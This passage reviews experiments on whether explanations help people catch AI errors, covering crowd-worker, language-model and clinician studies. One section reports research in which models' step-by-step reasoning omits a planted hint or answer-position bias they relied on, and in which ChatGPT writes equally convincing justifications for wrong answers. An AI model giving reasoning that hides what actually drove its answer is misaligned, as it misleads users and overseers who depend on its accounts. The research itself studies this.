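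Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence that an explanation can make people disagree with an AI without making them better at finding its errors. However, it tested only one kind of explanation on one task. All six of the AI's errors also fitted a gender stereotype, whereas some of a real system's errors would not.

### How closely people read explanations

People can use an explanation to find an error only if they read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while the others saw the importance of each feature as coloured highlights in the data table, as a bar chart or as a longer text.

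In one case, the researchers tested whether people read the explanation by hiding an instruction in it to choose the answer that went against both the data and the AI. Of the people shown this test, 87% failed it. This figure overstates how little people read in general, because this was the easiest case in the set. Everyone's first choice was correct and the AI agreed with it, so people had little reason to read on. Some may also have read the odd instruction and ignored it.

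The time people spent is better evidence. In 45% of cases, they made their final choice within five seconds of seeing the AI's suggestion. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. Quick readers were no less accurate than slow ones, so many of them may have judged that they did not need the explanation.

People who read explanations this way are unlikely to correct a mistake that they and the AI both make, even if the explanation contains the evidence. When the AI agrees with a person's wrong first choice, the person has little reason to study the explanation. Participants changed their answer in fewer than 1% of the cases where the AI agreed with them.

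People could tell good advice from bad to some extent. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 48% of cases if it was right. If it was wrong, they gave up their own correct answer in 34% of cases. The longer formats were more persuasive. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with the text and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart as with no explanation.

The text seemed to persuade people without experience of AI almost regardless of whether the AI was right. They switched in 77% of cases when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. Among people with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. These subgroup results are descriptive and warrant caution.

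Format may not be the only reason the versions differed in persuasiveness, because Spillner and colleagues tested them in two rounds. In the first, they tested the highlights and the version without explanations, using suggestions they had written in advance. In the second, they tested the text and the bar chart, using a working model. The AI was right in 73% of cases in both rounds, but it may not have made the same errors or given the same reasons.

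### Knowledge that only the person has

People should find it relatively easy to overrule an AI when they have information it lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, created this situation with 752 people who acted as hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both had a candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted more toward the correct decision than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating.

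One group saw only the AI's recommendation. A second also saw a brief version of its reasoning, and a third saw an extensive version with three lines of reasoning that all led to the same recommendation. Everyone made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement without the extra rating | Agreement with the extra rating | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
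|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People in all three groups relied on the AI less once they had the extra rating, as they should have. But those who could see its reasoning agreed with it about 4 points more often than those who could not, and they gained less accuracy from the extra rating. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that seeing the reasoning led people to make less use of what they knew.

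That conclusion is plausible, but the gains overstate the case somewhat. They are differences between the two halves of the experiment, and visible reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first half, when the AI was the better judge. Groups that start higher have less room to improve, so part of the smaller gain may come from better decisions in the first half rather than worse ones in the second. The study also reports overall agreement, so it does not show how much of the extra agreement in the second half was with wrong recommendations.

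The length of the reasoning made no detectable difference to agreement. This counts against both the idea that more detailed explanations make people disagree and the idea that each added argument makes an explanation more persuasive. Seeing any reasoning seems to have mattered most. The extra lines of reasoning gave people little to disagree with because they all supported the same recommendation. Making a decision first did not remove the effect, although a similar step seemed to protect people in the third apartment experiment. Chen, Gao and Liang adapted the reasoning from a language model's output, and such text may persuade people in ways that a highlighted word does not.

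### Combined results from many experiments

A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues combined experiments on whether explanations improve decisions made with AI. Mishra and colleagues report that it found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that explanations added nothing beyond the AI's prediction alone. They also cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. That analysis covers AI assistance in general rather than explanations, but it suggests that people often misjudge which advice to reject.

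Explanations can change how often people follow an AI's advice without changing their average accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and an explanation makes people follow its correct advice 3 percentage points more often and its wrong advice 9 points more often. Accuracy stays the same, because 0.75 × 3 equals 0.25 × 9, but overreliance increases. If the explanation lowered both rates by these amounts, accuracy would still be unchanged, but overreliance would decrease.

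Schoeffer and colleagues mention one exception to the average, an experiment by Lai and Tan in which explanations greatly improved people's ability to detect deception. But they caution that even such a gain may only reflect more agreement with an accurate AI. To show that explanations counteract automation bias, a meta-analysis would have to analyze how often people follow correct advice separately from how often they follow wrong advice, and many experiments do not report the two rates.

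### What crowd workers can and cannot show

Online experiments are well suited to testing whether changing an explanation changes people's behaviour. Researchers can randomly assign hundreds of people to different displays, keep the advice the same and know which advice is wrong. The participants are a reasonable sample of the people who might use an AI to value an apartment or a used car. In Spillner and colleagues' study, online participants initially did about as well as people in an earlier laboratory test, so they do not seem to have been careless.

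The experiments are less informative about how often people accept wrong advice in their own work. Schoeffer and colleagues paid an extra 5 pence for each correct answer, and Mishra and colleagues paid everyone the same £2.50. Participants had little to lose by accepting a wrong answer, which may have discouraged them from checking explanations. In the maze experiments, a larger bonus reduced overreliance. Lay participants may also lack the knowledge to recognise a bad reason. An experienced car dealer might see a fault in an AI's explanation that an ordinary buyer would miss, but Mishra and colleagues excluded dealers.

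Results from substitute tasks, such as predicting an AI's output, can also mislead. Spillner and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which such results did not predict how people performed when they made actual decisions with the AI. In the apartment experiments, too, people who saw the two-feature calculation were the best at predicting the model's estimates but no better at deciding when to follow them.

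Finally, the AI in these experiments was often wrong, in 25% of cases in Mishra and colleagues' study and 43% in Schoeffer and colleagues'. Frequent errors give researchers more data on wrong advice, but they also change how much an explanation affects accuracy. Suppose the AI in the used-car experiment had been right 95% of the time and the separate verdicts had changed the follow rates by the same amounts. Accuracy would have risen by more than 4 points instead of 2, even though people would still have accepted more of the wrong advice than they did without the verdicts.

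## Experiments with explanations written by language models

A feature attribution is calculated, so it depends on what the model computed. A language model, however, can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, right or wrong, and the explanation may not describe how the model reached that answer. Such explanations increased people's agreement with the AI in the used-car and hiring experiments.

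To prepare materials for an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain why the correct answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and also why the wrong answer was correct. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph in both cases, and the researchers made only minor edits. Participants later rated how well these paragraphs justified the answers, giving an average of 5.52 out of 7 for correct answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

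### Plausible and faithful explanations

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls an explanation plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and faithful if it reflects how the model made its decision. Written explanations are often plausible without being faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which the correct answer to every multiple-choice question in a series was in the same position, such as B. Two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, often chose that option, but their step-by-step reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When such a bias led models to a wrong answer, they still wrote detailed reasons for it.

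Newer models that reason at length before answering are more faithful, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a study in which they acknowledged relying on a planted hint less than 20% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X.

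An unfaithful explanation can still help a user catch an error, because the user can check an argument without knowing where it came from. A faithful explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning, but that reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear relationship between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct. So even a user who could recognise unfaithful explanations would not know which answers to reject.

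Most users probably can't recognise unfaithful explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which people trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as those with faithful ones. Kim and colleagues also observed 16 people using ChatGPT, and 9 took its explanations as an at least partly faithful account of how it had reached its answers.

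The length of a generated explanation may be an equally poor indicator of whether the answer is correct. People tend to prefer longer responses, so preference training may teach a model to write long explanations whether or not good evidence supports the answer.

### Longer explanations and confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of explanation length directly. Across two experiments, 301 participants each saw a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some saw multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional difficulty, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o.

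In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers scored how well people distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a person gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations therefore failed to convey much of the information in those probabilities about which answers were likely to be wrong.

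In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how certain they sounded. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The answers were the same in all three versions, so longer explanations did not come with better answers.

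People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with no reasons. But long explanations did not help them identify errors. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the data fitted the hypothesis of no difference about four times as well as the alternative.

Steyvers and colleagues did not report how often people accepted answers at each explanation length. However, if longer explanations make people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, people will probably follow both correct and wrong advice more often. Nourani and colleagues suggested the opposite about detailed explanations.

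The experiment did not separate the effect of length from that of content, because the long explanations also gave more reasons. Most participants also knew too little about the subjects to judge those reasons. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Readers who knew the subject might have made better use of the extra reasons.

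#### Doubt in words

People were also much less confident in an answer that began with "I am not sure" than in one that began with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings in which the two happened to match. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy, and they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

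However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. When they recognised that an answer was wrong, they still had to choose between three others.

Models can also generate false reasons for doubt. In one question, a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that both carts have the same velocity after the collision. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. An explanation like this could lead someone to reject a correct answer. Detail about uncertainty is useful only if the uncertainty is real, and readers can't tell from the wording whether it is.

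*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a smaller study, found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Its 28 participants tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions and found no evidence that the conditions substantially affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

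### Explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues measured how often people accepted correct and wrong answers. In their experiment, 308 participants each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The response came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources. Participants did not find out which answers were right.

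In the table, the accuracy figures are averages over the correct and wrong responses.

| Response | Follow rate, correct advice | Follow rate, wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation added | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources added | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources added | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When people saw only an answer, they followed wrong advice more often than correct advice, because Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. The wrong answer therefore often seemed more plausible.

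Adding an explanation made people accept more of both the correct and the wrong answers. Adding sources instead made them accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones. But when people saw both an explanation and sources, they accepted 77% of the wrong answers, almost as many as when they saw only an answer, so the explanation undid most of the reduction from adding sources.

The best version depends on how accurate the AI is. If people kept following its right and wrong answers as often as they did in this experiment, sources alone would lead to better decisions than sources with an explanation only when the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. Above about 75%, even an explanation without sources would lead to better decisions than sources alone, because people would reject less of the correct advice. Explanations would therefore be the better choice with a more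 accurate AI, although people would still accept more of its wrong answers than with sources alone. In practice, people would probably follow the AI at different rates, because the questions in this experiment were unusually misleading.

#### How people used the sources

Sources helped more than one might expect, given how rarely people opened them. Participants clicked on a link about a quarter of the time when they could, and 189 of the 308 never did. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not click, and 20% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so these groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they worked.

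Even the people who clicked accepted most of the wrong answers, although the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate. Poor sources could do harm if people took the mere presence of sources as a sign of quality. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that links made an answer more credible. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), citing sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions. People's trust did not always match the quality of the response.

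Explanations may also have discouraged people from checking further. When Theta was wrong, 65% of participants who saw only its answer wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% of those who also saw an explanation.

Asking for more detail did not help much either. The 16 people who used ChatGPT each answered three questions, then returned to them with suggested prompts, such as asking it to explain step by step or to say why it might be wrong. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

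### Whether more detail exposes contradictions

Unlike a bare answer, an explanation can contradict itself. Three of the 12 paragraphs that ChatGPT wrote in support of wrong answers contained a contradiction, while none of the 12 in support of correct answers did. In one of the three, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

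People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. This is the best evidence from these experiments for Nourani and colleagues' claim, because the shorter response lacked the detail that exposed the error. It also suggests that people rejected answers selectively, since only wrong answers came with contradictions.

However, the contradictions arose by chance in three questions, and people may have been more likely to reject the wrong answers to those questions anyway. With only 12 explanations of each kind, it could also be a coincidence that none of the correct answers had a contradictory explanation.

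The benefit was also too small to offset the persuasive effect of the other explanations. Averaged over responses with and without sources, people accepted about 73.2% of wrong answers when there was no explanation. If r is the share of wrong answers whose explanations contain a contradiction, then

follow rate for wrong advice = 0.833 × (1 − r) + 0.697 × r.

This falls below 0.732 only if r is more than about 0.74. Explanations would therefore reduce overreliance only if roughly three quarters of wrong answers had an explanation with a visible contradiction, compared with a quarter in the experiment.

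Longer explanations contain more statements that could contradict each other, but they also take more work to check. Kim and colleagues looked for contradictions by comparing every pair of statements in each paragraph, which takes 6 comparisons for four statements and 28 for eight. They expected most people to notice the contradictions in their short paragraphs, but warned that readers might miss them in longer or more technical text. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, longer explanations did not help people identify wrong answers, though the researchers did not count contradictions.

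More capable models may also contradict themselves less often in such obvious ways. A system could instead look for conflicts and point them out, as in Zhu and colleagues' tests with model raters. Readers would then get specific information about an error without having to find it in a long explanation.

### Law-school questions and visual puzzles

In one experiment, AI-generated explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the ten correctly. Each student saw its answers in one of four versions, with 20 students per version.

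The table shows the recovery rate, which is the share of the AI's wrong answers for which a student chose the correct answer instead.

| Version | Follow rate, correct advice | Recovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

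Students with generated explanations were significantly more accurate than those in every other group. They were also more accurate than ChatGPT-5, which answered 60% of these questions correctly. No group worked without AI, so it is unclear whether the students would have done as well on their own.

The recovery rate doesn't count cases where a student rejected the AI's wrong answer but then chose another wrong one, which was possible because each question had four options. The higher rate could therefore mean that students rejected more wrong answers, that they were better at finding the right one, or both. The evidence that recovery improved is weaker than the evidence that accuracy did, because it rests on 80 decisions per group and the paper reports pairwise comparisons only for accuracy. The paper also gives exactly the same test statistic for both, which may be a copying error.

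The explanations did not have the same effect on visual puzzles in which a person has to find the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel from eight options. Cohen and colleagues assigned 100 students to five groups of 20. The group without AI got 24.6% of the puzzles right, while the four groups with AI support got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The differences among those four were not significant.

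Students who saw explanations written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed 84.2% of its correct answers and recovered from 16.2% of its wrong ones. Students who saw the probability of each option followed 75.8% of correct answers and recovered from 37.5% of wrong ones. These differences were not significant, and the two groups saw answers from different models.

In a separate experiment, 27 students saw the AI's answer first and the explanation afterwards. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw a written explanation or a heatmap. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

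#### Why the explanations helped on one task

The most likely reason for the difference is that the LSAT explanations were easier to check. An LSAT question consists of a short passage and four written options, so a student can compare each statement in the explanation with the text. To check an explanation of a visual puzzle, the student has to turn a verbal description back into shapes. In the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a path drawn on the maze reduced overreliance, but the same path described in words did not.

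The LSAT explanations also covered all four options, while those for the visual puzzles covered only the option the model chose. For the LSAT, Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each option, summarizing it and explaining how it related to the argument. Even when the model chose the wrong option, students may have been able to compare its comments on that option with its comments on the right one. Fok and Weld had predicted that this kind of comparison would help.

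These reasons are plausible, but the experiments don't show which ones are correct. The tasks also differed in which model wrote the explanations and how capable it was at the task. Claude sometimes had trouble counting the shapes, and the researchers had to supply the numbers. A clearer test would use the same LSAT questions and vary whether the explanation covered one option or all four.

### Explanations alongside the evidence

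In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants could click to see the two documents the AI had based each verdict on. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

All participants saw the verdict and how certain the AI was. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Both kinds of explanation referred to specific parts of the documents.

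| Explanation | Used the verdict when correct | Used the verdict when wrong | Participants who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used correct or wrong verdicts. People who saw them were less likely to open all the documents, but this did no detectable harm. Some wrote that the explanations were useful summaries, or that they had noticed a mistake because an explanation didn't match a document.

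Warren and colleagues plausibly conclude that access to evidence helped people assess the verdicts, but every group had access, so the experiment did not measure its effect. Choosing to do more research is easier than rejecting a verdict, because it doesn't commit the person to another answer. The rates for wrong verdicts may therefore look better than they would if people had to make a final decision.

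Participants opened evidence far more often than those in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. The documents appeared within the task, whereas Kim and colleagues' links led to outside websites. The difference supports the idea that people check more when checking takes less effort, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

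People can still misjudge a claim after reading evidence about it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier fact-checking study, gave people generated explanations, retrieved passages or both. When they judged a claim wrongly, their average confidence was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was higher with passages than with explanations alone.

#### Trust and the use of evidence

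In Warren and colleagues' study, people who trusted the AI more said that they used its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less often (−0.29). Both relationships are weak, and trust accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in each. The researchers measured trust after the task, so people may have read the evidence because they distrusted the AI, or lost trust because the evidence showed its mistakes. Participants' comments support both possibilities.

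The paper reports a positive correlation of 0.43 between how much people trusted the AI and how often they used its verdicts across all participants, but negative correlations within each of the three groups. Both results could be true only if average trust differed greatly between the groups, and the researchers found no such difference. One set of figures is probably wrong, so the link between trust and reliance in this study is uncertain.

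In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested whether more detailed evidence changes trust and behaviour. They asked 26 researchers to edit text that a language model had written about scientific papers. Each researcher worked once with ordinary source citations and once with PaperTrail, a display that breaks the model's answer into separate claims. It shows which of those claims the papers support and which of the papers' own claims the answer leaves out.

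The detail PaperTrail added lowered the researchers' trust in the model but did not lead them to change significantly more of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think the researchers kept relying on the model because editing was demanding and they had limited time. The amount of editing is an imperfect measure of reliance, since a person can fix a serious error by changing one word or rewrite a correct sentence for style.

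## Experiments with clinicians

Most participants in the online experiments knew too little about the subject to judge an AI's reasons. If more detail helps anyone find an AI's errors, it should help clinicians, who are trained to judge whether a finding supports a diagnosis.

### Fuller and sparser explanations of a diagnosis

Alongside their own claim, Nourani and colleagues reported a finding from Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan's *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support* (2015). In that study, seven clinicians, none of them specialists in balance disorders, worked through written cases of invented patients with dizziness, falls or ringing in the ears. They typed in each patient's details, received a suggested diagnosis, and accepted or rejected it while thinking aloud. The researchers had written the suggestions and made half of them wrong.

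Each suggestion came with a percentage of certainty and a list of facts that supposedly supported it. Four clinicians saw lists that included the patient's history, symptoms and examination results, while the other three saw only the examination results.

| Explanation | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller | 12 of 13 (92%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
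| Sparser | 9 of 12 (75%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |

In a study by Bussone and colleagues, clinicians who saw fuller explanations accepted more of the system's correct suggestions and more of its wrong ones than clinicians who saw sparser explanations. Both groups were right about equally often. Trust rose in three of the four clinicians who saw the fuller explanations and in one of the three who saw the sparser ones. Bussone and colleagues concluded that fuller explanations encouraged overreliance on the system, while sparser ones led clinicians to rely too much on themselves.

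A study of seven people is too small to establish this, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. Even if every judgement had been independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the acceptance of wrong suggestions about 45% of the time. In each group, one clinician accepted every suggestion, and another accepted three of the four correct suggestions and one of the four wrong ones. The whole difference between the groups therefore comes from the remaining three clinicians, one of whom completed only four cases.

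The clinicians' comments are more informative than the counts. Those who saw only examination results assumed that the system had ignored the patient's history and symptoms, so they thought less of it. They may have relied on their own judgment because the system's method seemed poor, not because the explanation was short. People in Haubitz and colleagues' forecasting experiment reacted similarly to an algorithm that looked too simple.

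The fuller list impressed some clinicians, although it gave them no new information. One took it as proof that the system was matching the patient to up-to-date medical knowledge. Another pointed out that it only repeated what the clinician had just typed in. Clinicians cannot use such a list to check a diagnosis, so any effect it had on agreement probably came from making the system look competent.

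The certainty percentages had little effect. Clinicians accepted 21 of 26 suggestions shown with high certainty and 18 of 26 shown with low certainty, and four clinicians did not understand what the percentages meant. Ignoring them was sensible, because the researchers had made them unrelated to whether the suggestions were correct. The clinicians wanted evidence against the suggested diagnosis, the weight of each finding, and a list of other diagnoses to consider.

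*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* supports at least the effect on trust. Dermatologists in the study trusted a system more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it added written reasons and marked regions of the image.

### Heatmaps that exposed a biased model

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a much larger experiment in JAMA. It tested the idea, encouraged by US regulators, that clinicians will notice a faulty model if they can see its reasoning.

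The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. After two cases without AI, they saw six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that counted most toward the prediction.

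Clinicians working without AI were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, and the accuracy each change implies.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2), or 75.9% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9), or 77.4% |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2), or 61.7% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9), or 63.9% |

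With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the difference was not significant (−2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have had no effect or recovered up to about two thirds of the lost accuracy, and the best estimate is about a fifth.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered this fault obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model when they saw it. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have.

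Hospital clinicians know that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, but they may have missed that the colours showed what the model had used, or that a coloured spine meant the model was responding to age. In Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment, people reacted to highlighted words with plain meanings, such as "wife", by disagreeing more, though no more accurately. A heatmap takes more interpretation than such words do, and clinicians who make treatment decisions may be less used to these images than radiologists are.

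Heatmaps also seem to add little when a model works well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. Highlighting the regions behind the prediction raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

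### Changing the advice instead of the explanation

Adam and colleagues also used a biased model in their crisis hotline experiment, but they varied whether it gave a recommendation or a flag, and included no explanation with either.

Each participant read eight call summaries in which the researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion. Without AI, clinicians were no more likely to send the police to African-American or Muslim men than to others. When the biased model gave recommendations, the clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. When the same model gave flags, neither difference was significant (odds ratios 1.12 and 0.79).

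The biased model's recommendations had much the same effect on non-experts, with ratios of 1.55 and 1.72. Clinical experience therefore gave little protection, perhaps because choosing between police and medical help is not a typical medical question.

Clinicians still responded to flags from the unbiased model, which makes the flags look especially promising. But a rough calculation from the overlapping confidence intervals puts the difference between responses to the two models' flags just short of statistical significance. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, they were judging the model as a whole rather than picking out the calls where it was wrong.

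The experiment suggests that a designer who wants clinicians to think for themselves should first consider whether the system needs to recommend an action, and then decide how much it should explain.

### Written explanations of skin diagnoses

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026 under a different title) compared laypeople and doctors and tested four versions of an AI's advice. The basic version gave a prediction and the model's confidence. The others added a heatmap, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V.

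#### Laypeople judging moles

In the lay experiment, 623 people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI classified 10 of the 12 correctly. The table shows the percentage-point change in people's accuracy from their judgements without AI to their judgements with it.

| Version | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
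| Heatmap added | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images added | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation added | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The paper prints these changes with per cent signs, but they are percentage points. Ten twelfths of 13.4 minus two twelfths of 21.1 is 7.7, which matches the overall gain with written explanations.

There were only two possible answers, so the changes also show how far people moved toward the AI. With written explanations, they matched its correct answers 13.4 percentage points more often than before and its wrong answers 21.1 points more often. Both increases were larger than with the prediction alone. The written explanations made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, as they had in the used-car experiment.

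In the paper's statistical model, the extra loss with written explanations, compared with the prediction alone, was 4.8 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). The effect is significant, but its size is uncertain, and each person saw only two wrong predictions. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the versions.

If the table is taken at face value, written explanations lead to higher average accuracy than the prediction alone whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. Across all versions, accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11 points, which implies a gain of only about 1 point on melanomas. People mainly raised fewer false alarms, which are less dangerous than missed cancers.

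Obviously false explanations were rare. More often, the explanation treated a feature that was only partly present or hard to see as a sign of the predicted diagnosis. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation correctly pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. A reader without medical training could confirm this in the photograph and become more convinced of the wrong diagnosis.

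Checking a detail helps only if the person knows what that detail implies. A wall across a maze path proves that the path is wrong, but an uneven mole may or may not be cancerous.

#### Physicians naming skin diseases

The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin diseases, without any patient history, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Working alone, physicians put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. With the AI, this rose by 21.5 percentage points.

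Wrong AI predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy in any of the four versions. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, likewise says that their expertise protected them.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Physicians were right 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall, whereas laypeople started at about 70%. Accuracy also doesn't measure how often physicians followed wrong advice, because with so many possible answers they can switch from one wrong diagnosis to another. For example, if a patient has Lyme disease and a physician changes "eczema" to "psoriasis" because the AI suggested it, the physician has accepted a wrong output but accuracy stays the same. To measure automation bias here, the researchers would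 have to report how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

The comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task avoids some of these problems. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were never right on a case the AI got wrong. Students were about 7 percentage points more likely than physicians to be deferential, after adjustment for other characteristics. People with less knowledge of skin disease were also more likely to be deferential.

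But this measure partly reflects skill. A physician who ignored the AI and got 11.5% of cases right would miss both of the two cases the AI got wrong 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885). If that physician also got any other case right, the study would count them as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw the AI. Less skilled people are less likely to solve the cases the AI gets wrong, even if they ignore it.

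Written explanations helped physicians least, improving their accuracy by 17.7 points, about 8 points less than the prediction alone did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best without an explanation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27). Written explanations may have helped in another way, since physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with them (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08).

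### Three formats for radiologists

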